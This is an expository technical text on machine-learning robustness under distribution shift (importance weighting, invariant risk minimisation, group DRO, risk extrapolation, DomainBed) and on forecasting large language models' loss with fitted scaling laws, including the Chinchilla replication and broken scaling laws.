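Suppose each classifier returns 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target inputs between 0.2 and 1.2. Two classifiers disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, and the probability of any interval differs by at most 0.2 between the two distributions, so d/2 is 0.2. If some threshold classifies every input correctly, λ is zero, and a classifier with a training error of 5 per cent has a target error of at most 5 + 20 = 25 per cent.

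A developer with unlabelled target inputs can estimate d by training a classifier to tell them apart from the training inputs. The more mistakes this classifier makes, the smaller the estimated distance. But estimating λ requires target labels. In the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels, d is zero, yet any classifier's errors on the training and target distributions add up to 1, so the bound allows a target error of 100 per cent. In OOD generalisation the developer has no target inputs either, so d is also unknown.

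### Three groups of methods

Liu and colleagues group the methods by which part of the learning process they change: the representation of the inputs, the model that maps this representation to an outcome, or the training objective.

Unsupervised representation learning tries to find useful features before the model is trained on labels. Some of these methods aim for a disentangled representation, in which separate features stand for separate factors, such as an object's shape and its background. They need varied unlabelled data and assume that the separated factors will matter for the later task. Liu and colleagues report that later research questioned whether disentangling helps with such tasks.

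Supervised learning often uses a record of which environment each training case came from. An environment, also called a domain, is a set of conditions under which data were collected, such as one hospital or one camera. One approach looks for features that have the same distribution in every environment. This shrinks the distance term in the bound, but it can raise λ. Suppose 30 per cent of patients in one hospital have a disease and 60 per cent in another. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must diagnose the disease equally often in both, so its error rates in the two hospitals add up to at least 30 per cent.

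The third group, optimisation, changes the training objective to cover a range of possible target distributions. Importance weighting is a domain adaptation technique because it uses inputs from the target distribution.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift by making some training cases count more than others. If an input x has probability q(x) in training and p(x) in the target distribution, its weight is

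w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Importance weighting trains a model to minimise a weighted average loss. Each training input x has the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p is the target density and q is the training density. Because q(x) · w(x) equals p(x), the weighted loss on the training distribution is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution. The method needs unlabelled target inputs, or some other way to estimate the ratio, and it assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

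Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes, but the target has equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. Half of the weighted average now depends on 100 photographs, which makes it noisier. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 360 photographs. With only 10 night photographs among the 1,000, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. With none, computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

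Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an upper limit on the target error that loosens as the effective sample size falls. They also prove that, in a large sample, adding inputs never raises the effective sample size. If each of ten independent inputs alone would reduce it to 80 per cent of the actual sample size, all ten together would reduce it to about 11 per cent. They therefore recommend selecting or combining inputs before weighting.

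A few very large weights can make importance weighting fail even when the training inputs cover the whole target range. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri tested the method on two-dimensional data in which both distributions were mixtures of Gaussians. When the training Gaussians were 0.3 times as wide as the target Gaussians, the classifier's error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the width, learning succeeded. For Gaussians, the variance of the weights is finite only if the training width is more than about 0.71 times the target width. Below that, a few extreme points can determine which classifier the method selects.

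Developers often cap the largest importance weights, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate towards the training distribution. Cortes and colleagues caution that capping does not always improve performance. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead penalises large squared weights while a network learns the density ratio.

### Invariant risk minimisation

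Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for data in which some relationships change between environments and others do not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes looking for features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. The method needs labelled data from at least two environments and a record of which environment each example came from.

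Their introductory example has two inputs. To make it concrete, let x₁ be the rainfall upstream of a town, y the level of the river in the town, and x₂ the reading of a gauge further downstream, all relative to their averages:

y = x₁ + noise with variance v

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The variance of x₁ is also v, which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Least squares with both inputs gives x₁ a coefficient of 1/(v + 1) and x₂ a coefficient of v/(v + 1). These are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. With x₁ (rainfall) as the only input, its coefficient is 1 in both environments.

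Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the gauge, because using it gives an average squared error of about 1, compared with 10 and 20 for rainfall alone. But if the gauge breaks and always reads 1,000, the model's prediction will be wrong by more than 900, while a prediction from rainfall alone is unaffected.

To find the stable rule, IRM adds a penalty to the risk Rₑ in each environment e:

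objective = sum over environments of [Rₑ(f) + β · (slope of Rₑ(w · f) at w = 1)²]

The number w multiplies all the predictions of f. If changing w slightly from 1 would lower the risk in some environment, f is not the best rule there, so the slope of the risk at w = 1 is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

For a predictor c · x₂, the slope is zero when c = v/(v + 0.5), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, so no nonzero c makes the slope zero in both. Only two linear predictors of x₁ and x₂ have no penalty in either environment. One is x₁, and the other always returns zero and has twice the risk. With a large enough β, IRM therefore selects x₁, the rainfall, and this rule stays correct for any v.

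Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on images of coloured digits. The label was whether the digit was 5 or higher, with 25 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the target environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training and 17.1 per cent on the target. IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent on the target, close to the limit of 75 per cent for a model that ignores colour.

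IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others vary by environment. In the linear case, IRM uses only the stable features if there are more environments than varying features, and otherwise relies partly on the varying ones. Images may have many varying features, but datasets usually have few environments.

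For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can score almost perfectly on the IRM objective and match the stable rule on nearly all training cases, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in environments far from the training ones. If the unstable correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. IRM also does not help with pure covariate shift, because the relation between the full set of inputs and the outcome is then already the same in every environment.

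### Distributionally robust optimisation and risk extrapolation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the predictor with the lowest risk under the worst distribution in a specified set. With a single training environment, the set usually contains all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Group DRO uses several environments and minimises the highest risk among them. This protects against changes in how common each environment is, whether the environments differ by covariate shift or concept shift. It can help considerably with rare groups, which have little influence on the average risk.

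A model's loss on a mixture of training environments is never higher than its loss on the worst single one, so group DRO does not prepare it for shifts that go beyond all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes risk extrapolation (REx) for such shifts. REx assumes that the target differs from the training environments in the same way as they differ from each other, but possibly by more. Like IRM, it needs labelled data from several environments.

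The table shows the difference on the coloured digits. It gives the error rates, in per cent, of a predictor that uses only colour and one that uses only the digit's shape.

| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 20 | 25 |
| Second training environment | 10 | 25 |
| Average, as in ordinary training | 15 | 25 |
| Largest, as in group DRO | 20 | 25 |
| One step beyond the first environment, as in REx | 30 | 25 |
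| Target | 90 | 25 |

The colour predictor has an error of 20 per cent in the first environment and 10 per cent in the second. One version of REx adds this 10-point difference to the higher error, giving 2 · 20 − 10 = 30 per cent, and so selects the shape predictor. Ordinary training and group DRO both select the colour predictor.

The simpler version, V-REx, penalises differences in risk directly:

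objective = sum of the risks + β · variance of the risks

When errors are expressed as fractions, the colour predictor scores 0.30 + 0.0025β and the shape predictor scores 0.50, so V-REx chooses shape once β is above 80. In experiments with neural networks, V-REx reached 68.7 per cent accuracy on the target, compared with 22.3 per cent for group DRO. V-REx also did better than IRM on versions of the task that added covariate shift.

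REx fails when some environments are noisier than others, because the best possible rule then has unequal risks. In the river example, predicting from rainfall gives risks of 10 and 20. Using a coefficient of 0.09 for rainfall and 0.91 for the gauge gives risks of 0.91 and 0.99, which are both lower and more similar. V-REx would therefore choose the gauge for any β, while IRM would not.

Preparing for the worst case can also reduce accuracy in more typical cases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that chooses a share of environments, such as 90 per cent, and minimises the level below which risk stays in that share. Risk can be expected to stay below this level in the same share of new environments only if the new and training environments are drawn independently from the same distribution of environments.

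### Comparison with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of tests for comparing methods for generalising to unseen distributions under equal conditions. They ran nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment as the target, and repeated the study three times with new random choices. They trained 45,900 networks in all. When they used a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training on the pooled environments outperformed the best published results on the four datasets where they made this comparison.

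The study also compared three ways of choosing the training settings. The first is to choose the settings that do best on held-out cases from the training environments. The second is to leave out one training environment at a time, train on the rest, and choose the settings that do best on the omitted environments. The third is to use labelled cases from the target environment, which a developer would not normally have. The table shows the average target accuracy in per cent for five of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD match feature distributions across environments.

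| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen by leaving one out | Chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method improved on ordinary training by more than one point on average. On the coloured digits, averaged over three choices of target environment, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5 per cent when the researchers chose the settings using data from the target environment. When they used data from the training environments instead, the scores were 51.8 and 52.0 per cent. IRM's advantage on this task therefore depended on data from the target environment. V-REx's developers later tested it on four of the datasets, and it also scored within a point of ordinary training on each.

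Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility of better methods. They also questioned whether some of the datasets were realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons, for example, could label a few cartoons.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that the choice of datasets explains much of why pooling data from different environments is hard to beat. In the usual image benchmarks, one classifier can be right in every environment because a dog has the same label in a photograph and a painting. They prove that a predictor that ignores the environment is suboptimal when the correct label depends on the environment.

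Suppose two equally large groups of readers judge whether sentences are offensive. On some sentences, 90 per cent of one group say yes and 90 per cent of the other say no. A model that predicts a reader's judgement from the sentence alone is wrong half the time on these, but one that also uses the reader's group is wrong 10 per cent of the time. This gain requires information about the new environment at the time of use, such as a reader's age or unlabelled text the reader has written.

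### Pretrained models and averaging

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) later improved the ordinary method too, by tuning the length of training, retraining on all the available data and starting from better pretrained networks. It also averaged a network's parameters during training, which acts somewhat like averaging the predictions of an ensemble. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50 on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent. The best earlier combination of methods in the paper's comparison, which also averaged parameters, reached 68.1 per cent. Adding one of the specialised methods to *ERM++* gave 69.4 per cent.

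Accuracy with ViT-B, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network), was 78.6 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the earlier version of ordinary training. This matched the accuracy of the best specialised method in the comparison, which also adjusted its parameters on the test data. The methods did not all start from the same pretrained network, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the training objective.

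The choice of network can matter as much as the method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four datasets. With ResNet-50, ordinary training scored 59.8 per cent, IRM 52.2 per cent and SAGM, the best of the ResNet-50 methods listed, 61.9 per cent. Ordinary training with a small vision transformer also scored 61.9 per cent. However, on wildlife photographs from new locations, the transformer scored 42.0 per cent and ResNet-50 47.2 per cent.

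By 2025, networks pretrained on images and their captions were among the most widely used starting points, according to *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025). Pretraining can also make the shift smaller, as it may have done for the network pretrained on Instagram images. Teterwak and colleagues observe that the pretraining images often resemble the target more than the labelled training images do, so further training can erase useful features. Liu and colleagues note that the photographs in PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, resemble those in ImageNet, on which many of the networks were pretrained.

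Specialised objectives can still help when the pretrained network is the same for every method. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only what came after it. Its method beat recent alternatives by an average of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets. The choice of method mattered little on PACS photographs, where the pretrained network already did nearly as well as possible. The gains were larger on stylised images and on VLCS, a dataset that combines photographs from four collections.

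In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, ordinary training remains a strong baseline, though some newer methods give moderate gains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation and notes that large gaps remain on natural shifts such as new hospitals and satellite images.

### Scaling laws as a case of missing data

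A forecaster who has pilot runs from several model families, with different designs or training texts, can treat each family as an environment. A scaling exponent that is the same in every family is more likely to hold for a new family than one that varies. The forecaster could also choose the curve whose largest error across the families is smallest, as in group DRO. Both methods help prepare for a change of family, but if the runs of every family stop at the same compute, the data cannot show a bend that affects all of them beyond that point.

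Importance weighting cannot fill this gap either, because no pilot run is at the target scale. Giving more weight to the largest runs may still reduce bias if the curve changes gradually, but it increases the variance. In the earlier example with four pilot runs, fitting the line to only the two largest raises the variance multiplier at the target from 4.3 to 25.

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined range of its training environments. They therefore assume that the stable rule has a simple form, such as a straight line, which can continue beyond the data. A scaling law likewise assumes a formula that continues beyond the observed scales. If another model family already has a run at the target scale, the forecaster can check whether the formula held there and assume that the new family will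 behave similarly. The forecaster cannot make this check for a run larger than any before it.

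## Predicting a large model's loss from small models

Even when one scaling law holds from the smallest pilot run to the target run, small errors in the fitted parameters can produce large errors in the forecast.

### Fitting the curve

A developer first chooses a recipe, which sets the design, training text and training settings for a model of any size. The developer then measures the pilot runs' losses on held-out text and fits the formula L(C) = E + A · C^(−α) to them, where C is compute and the fitted values are the floor E, the amplitude A and the exponent α. To predict the large model's loss, the developer puts its planned compute into the fitted formula.

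*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the simplest definition of the closest curve, the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and measured losses. Most work on language models follows Hoffmann and colleagues, who published the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022. They compared the logarithms of predicted and measured losses, so that errors count roughly as percentages, and used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with larger ones. With their settings, a run that misses the curve by 2 per cent counts 39 times as much as one that misses by 0.1 per cent. With squared errors it would count 400 times as much, so a single outlying run could distort the whole curve.

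Unlike for a straight line, no formula gives the best parameters directly, so a computer has to start from a guess and adjust it until the fit stops improving. Because this search can stop at a point that is not the best overall, Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from 4,500 different guesses and kept the best result.

Starting a search from many points does not guarantee a good fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested a similar search with 3,125 starting points on four published sets of pilot runs. The fitting loss it reached was between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible value. They measured this gap with an algorithm that searches the whole parameter space. It rewrites the law so that raising any parameter raises every predicted loss. For any box of parameter values, the predictions at the two extreme corners then bound all the predictions inside the box, and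 so bound how good a fit the box can contain. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit found so far, halves the others, and stops when no remaining box could improve the fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A curve that fits the pilot runs well is weak evidence about the target model's loss. Zhao and Ren recommend leaving some pilot scales out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts their losses. If the errors rise or fall steadily with scale, the curve's slope or floor may be changing.

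### How parameter errors reach the forecast

Differentiating L = E + A · C^(−α) shows what a small error in each parameter does to the forecast:

error in L ≈ ΔE + C^(−α) · ΔA − A · C^(−α) · ln C · Δα

Here C is compute in multiples of the smallest pilot run. An error in the floor shifts the forecast by its full amount at every scale, while an error in the amplitude matters less as compute grows, because C^(−α) shrinks.

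An error in the exponent α changes the excess loss by a percentage that keeps growing with ln C. But the excess loss itself shrinks, so the effect on the predicted loss peaks where C^α is about 2.7 and then declines. Far from the data, an error in the floor E therefore matters most. If the true law has E = 1.7, A = 1 and α = 0.1, a forecaster who uses α = 0.11 but has E and A right will predict a loss that is too low by 0.033 at 1,000 times the smallest pilot's compute, 0.032 at a million times and 0.024 at a billion times.

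The fit estimates all three parameters together, so an error in one comes with errors in the others that hide it within the pilot range.

### Why the floor and the exponent are hard to tell apart

Let x count tenfold steps of compute, so that x = 3 means 1,000 times the compute of the smallest pilot run. Compare two scaling laws:

low-floor curve: L = 1.7 + 10^(−0.1x)

high-floor curve: L = 1.9 + 0.8 · 10^(−0.1415x)

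| x | Low-floor curve | High-floor curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0.000 |
| 1.5 | 2.408 | 2.391 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.201 | 2.201 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 1.951 | 2.013 | 0.062 |
| 9 | 1.826 | 1.943 | 0.117 |

If the pilot runs lie between x = 0 and x = 3, the curves differ by at most about 0.017 in that range. At x = 6, a thousand times beyond the largest pilot run, they differ by 0.062, and the gap approaches 0.2, the difference between the floors, as x grows.

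At x = 3, the high-floor curve's floor is 0.2 higher than the low-floor curve's and its excess loss is 0.2 lower, so the two curves give the same loss. At x = 9, the low-floor curve has only 0.126 of excess loss left, which is less than the 0.2 difference between the floors. The high-floor curve would therefore give a higher loss even if its excess were zero.

The pilot runs can separate the two curves only by how much they bend. A straight line from x = 0 to x = 3 would pass through 2.451 at the midpoint. The low-floor curve lies 0.043 below this line and the high-floor curve 0.060 below it. Writing u for ln C and expanding the law for small αu gives the general reason:

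L ≈ (E + A) − Aα · u + (Aα²/2) · u²

The level of the pilot losses determines E + A, and their slope determines Aα. Many combinations of floor, amplitude and exponent share these two values, and only the last term, the curvature, distinguishes them. Over a narrow range of compute, the curvature is tiny. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses this weakness and suggests spreading the pilot runs over a wider range or using a law with fewer parameters. Adding more power-law terms makes the problem worse, even if the true curve contains them.

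A fitted curve with the wrong floor can match the pilot runs more closely than the two curves above match each other. Suppose the low-floor curve is correct, and a forecaster with pilot runs at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 wrongly fixes the floor at 1.9. The best-fitting amplitude and exponent are then about 0.805 and 0.138, and the fitted curve differs from the four true losses by at most 0.009. In the seed comparisons described earlier, the standard deviation of a language model's loss was between 0.0027 and 0.0082, so an error of this size could be mistaken for noise. The forecast at x = 6 would be too high by 0.068.

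The cost of not knowing the floor can be calculated. If each of the four pilot losses has independent noise with standard deviation σ, a least-squares fit near the low-floor curve has approximately these standard errors:

| Forecast | Floor known | Floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| At x = 6 | 0.83σ | 5.4σ |
| At x = 9 | 0.66σ | 10σ |

With σ = 0.003, the standard error of the forecast at x = 6 is about 0.0025 if the forecaster knows the floor and 0.016 if the floor must be fitted. The standard error of the fitted floor is about 19σ, or 0.06. As with a fitted straight line, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements. When the floor is fitted, the weights at x = 6 are roughly 1.7, −3.0, −1.5 and 3.9, so if the largest pilot run's final loss is 0.01 too high, the forecast rises by 0.039.

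Fits to real models have the same weakness. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. *Predict before you train* could not determine the floor for the particle-physics models mentioned earlier. Any value from 0 to about 0.2 was consistent with the pilot runs, because a different exponent for the amount of data could compensate. The law still predicted the losses of larger models to within one per cent, but an undetermined floor matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the pilot runs.

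Lourie and colleagues caution against choosing between two model designs by extrapolating both loss curves and picking the lower one. At large enough scales, this only compares the estimated floors of the two curves, and those estimates are unreliable until the losses begin to level off. In their experiments, extrapolating over one order of magnitude worked.

In the two-input law, model parameters N and training tokens D rise together if every pilot run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The fit can then separate their effects only through the difference between their exponents. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that this problem gets worse when the exponents are close or the pilot models are similar in size. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports signs that scaling laws have fewer degrees of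 freedom than researchers typically assume, so the fitted parameters of published laws may also be less independent than the formula suggests.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. At x = 6, the high-floor curve's loss is 2.013 and the low-floor curve's is 1.951. The low-floor curve reaches 2.013 with about a ninth of the compute the high-floor curve needs, while the high-floor curve needs about 270 times more compute than the low-floor curve to reach 1.951. Mlodozeniec and Frei give a similar example with artificial data. Two fits were both within 1 per cent of the lowest possible fitting loss, but at 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

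For the four published sets of pilot runs, other curves fitted at least as well as the one from the standard search. At 300 times the largest pilot's compute, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Part of that range comes from the search stopping short of the best fit. A better search would narrow the range, but the artificial example shows that it would not always remove it.

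### The Chinchilla replication

The Chinchilla law is the best-known case in which fitting errors changed a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide compute between parameters and training text. Two of their three methods supported training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The third method fitted the two-input law, E + F / N^a + G / D^b, and implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale.

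Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method. They did not have the losses, so they recovered them from a figure in the original paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This gave them data for 245 runs. They left out five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on very little text for their size, and fitted the law to the other 240.

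| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| F | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| G | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| a (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| b (tokens) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

G is five times as large in the refit, and its standard error is more than half its value. G can vary this much because, within the range of the data, a change in the exponent b largely offsets the change in G. The two laws also diverge much as the low-floor and high-floor curves do. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both predict a loss of about 2.53. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is larger than any model in the fit, the original law predicts 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97.

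The results differed mainly because the original optimiser stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging does not change which parameters are best, but it makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller. The improvements therefore fell below the optimiser's stopping threshold before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation after the first version of the replication appeared.

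The same fault made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow. The best number of model parameters grows as a power of compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. They estimated it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law to many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the answer varies. Each refit also stopped early, so the law's parameters barely moved from their starting values and the answers were almost identical.

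Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for this power, which gives an 80 per cent interval about 0.046 wide, some 46 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required about 46² ≈ 2,100 times as many runs as their 240, or about 500,000, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

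Rounding added a separate error. The paper printed b as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data term about 13 per cent too large ((10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13). This raises the predicted loss by about 0.04. Restoring the missing digits removed most of the visible misfit. The remaining difference from the refit was far too large to be due to chance, and it affected the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.

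With the corrected fit, the third method also recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, like the other two. Reading losses from a coloured figure adds some error, but the original authors' confirmation makes that an unlikely explanation for the result. The pilot runs were adequate for the main recommendation, and the faults were in the stopping rule and the printed digits.

### How accurate loss forecasts have been

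Researchers usually report forecast errors as percentages of the total loss, which can make them look smaller than they are. On the low-floor curve, the loss falls only from 2.201 to 1.951 between x = 3 and x = 6, so a forecast of no improvement over the largest pilot run would be only 13 per cent too high. Near x = 6, a forecast 0.2 per cent too high is equivalent to misjudging compute by 17 per cent. An error of 0.6 per cent is equivalent to misjudging it by a factor of about 1.6, and an error of 2.3 per cent by a factor of about 5.

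Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) ran an early systematic test in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They fitted a law that predicts error from model size and amount of data, with a floor below which error cannot fall and an adjustment for models so small that they do no better than guessing. In one test they fitted the law only to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, then predicted the error for all larger combinations of model and dataset size. The largest of these needed about 128 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit.

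The mean error was 4.5 per cent for image classifiers on ImageNet and 0.5 per cent for language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These are averages of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The standard deviations were 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, so the typical size of an error was roughly 6.5 per cent for the image classifiers and 1.8 per cent for the language models. The largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

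Later work has reduced the errors partly by changing the formula. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and tokens, so the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much text it reads. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two do interact in a large public collection of training runs called Farseer. Increasing both lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore added one exponent, k:

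L(N, D) = E + (F / N^a + G / D^b)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on the researchers' own runs at Meta.

In their main test of predicting loss at higher compute, they sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by the ratio of tokens to parameters. They held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted each law once to the remaining runs. If the model sizes rise in even steps, the largest held-out run in a group used roughly 16 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. The average error was 0.60 per cent for the new law and 2.34 per cent for the Chinchilla form. Fitting a separate simple power law to each group gave 0.99 per cent.

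Other tests held out the largest models, the longest training runs, or a few runs with both larger models and longer training than the rest. The table gives the average error in per cent.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla form | Skaling |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Farseer, more text | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Farseer, well beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Meta's runs, larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
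| Meta's runs, more text | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Meta's runs, well beyond both | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The new law's advantage is less certain at the furthest extrapolations. It was far more accurate than the Chinchilla form on Meta's three furthest runs, which used about ten times the compute of any other run in the set, but hardly more accurate on Farseer's seven furthest runs, which trained models with up to 25 billion parameters. The Chinchilla form had accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss within the range of both sets, so a close fit did not guarantee a good forecast. On the original Chinchilla runs, where k was closer to 1, the two laws were about equally accurate.

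The new law also left the value of the floor uncertain. On Farseer, the fitted floor was 0.45 with the Chinchilla form and 0.03 with the extra exponent. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. A smaller k also makes the curve flatten more slowly, and none of the runs was large enough to show whether the flattening came from k or from a floor.

*Practical Scaling Laws* compared six formulas on nine sets of runs, holding out roughly the tenth of each set that used the most compute. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was about 2 per cent on the original Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, but 9 to 10 per cent on two other sets of language models. The paper's own formula, which also accounts for repeated data and overfitting, reduced these errors to between 0.5 and 6 per cent. On one set its typical error was 1.4 per cent, but refitting it to resampled pilot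 runs gave errors from 0.5 to 9 per cent. A single good forecast may therefore depend partly on which pilot runs the developer happened to train.

Forecasts also become harder when the target differs from the pilot runs in several ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger, some of which were trained on the same text up to 64 times. The typical error was about 8 per cent, against 5 per cent on the runs used for fitting. An 8 per cent error would be far too large for choosing between two similar designs, although the paper describes the result as a clean transfer.

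*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) studied looped language models, which pass their internal signals through the same layers several times. Its law predicted the losses of separately trained models with 140 and 370 million parameters to within 1.3 and 0.8 per cent. The pilot runs used the same two sizes, so the test covered new combinations of looping and training text but not larger models.

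In most of these tests, the researchers already had the large runs' losses when they chose the formula. A forecast published before the run is stronger evidence, because nobody can adjust the formula to suit the result. OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-4 early in the run but gave few details.

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has registered forecasts in advance. The largest model in its Delphi series has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens using 10²³ operations. A forecast from runs with 300 times less compute came within 0.2 per cent of that model's final loss, according to the description of a smaller model in the series, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The forecast extrapolated further than most of the retrospective tests and had a much smaller error, but it was tested on only one run from a carefully controlled series.

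In spring 2026 Marin registered a second forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). Its training also took about 10²³ operations. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the predicted loss as 2.252, and the run finished below it. A lower loss is better, but a miss in either direction counts as an error when testing the scaling law.

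## When larger models do not follow the fitted curve

The standard errors in the previous section are valid only if the pilot runs and the target run lie on the same curve. If the curve changes between them, which is a concept shift, the forecaster cannot estimate the resulting error from the scatter of the pilot runs.

The low-floor curve is L = 1.7 + 10^(−0.1x), where x counts tenfold steps of compute and the pilot runs lie at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the exponent drops from 0.1 to 0.05 at x = 4, the loss at x = 6 is 2.016 instead of 1.951. With the standard error of about 0.016 calculated earlier, a typical 95 per cent interval runs from 1.92 to 1.98 and does not contain the actual loss.

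### Bends in the curve

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves that bend. With one bend, or "break", it is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α) · [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

Here d is the compute at which the break occurs, c is the change in the exponent, and f sets how gradual the change is. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves the ordinary scaling law. Well above d, the last factor is close to (C/d)^(−c), so the exponent becomes α + c. In the example above, c is −0.05. Each further break adds another factor of the same kind. On a log-log plot of excess loss against compute, the curve consists of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. Unlike an ordinary scaling law, it can also rise for a while.

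The formula also applies to other outcomes, such as error rates, and to other measures of scale, such as the amount of training data. Caballero and colleagues tested it on a public collection of scaling results. For each task, they fitted the formula to runs with less training data, used it to predict the results of runs with more data, and compared its errors with those of four simpler formulas. Their formula had the lowest error on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks.

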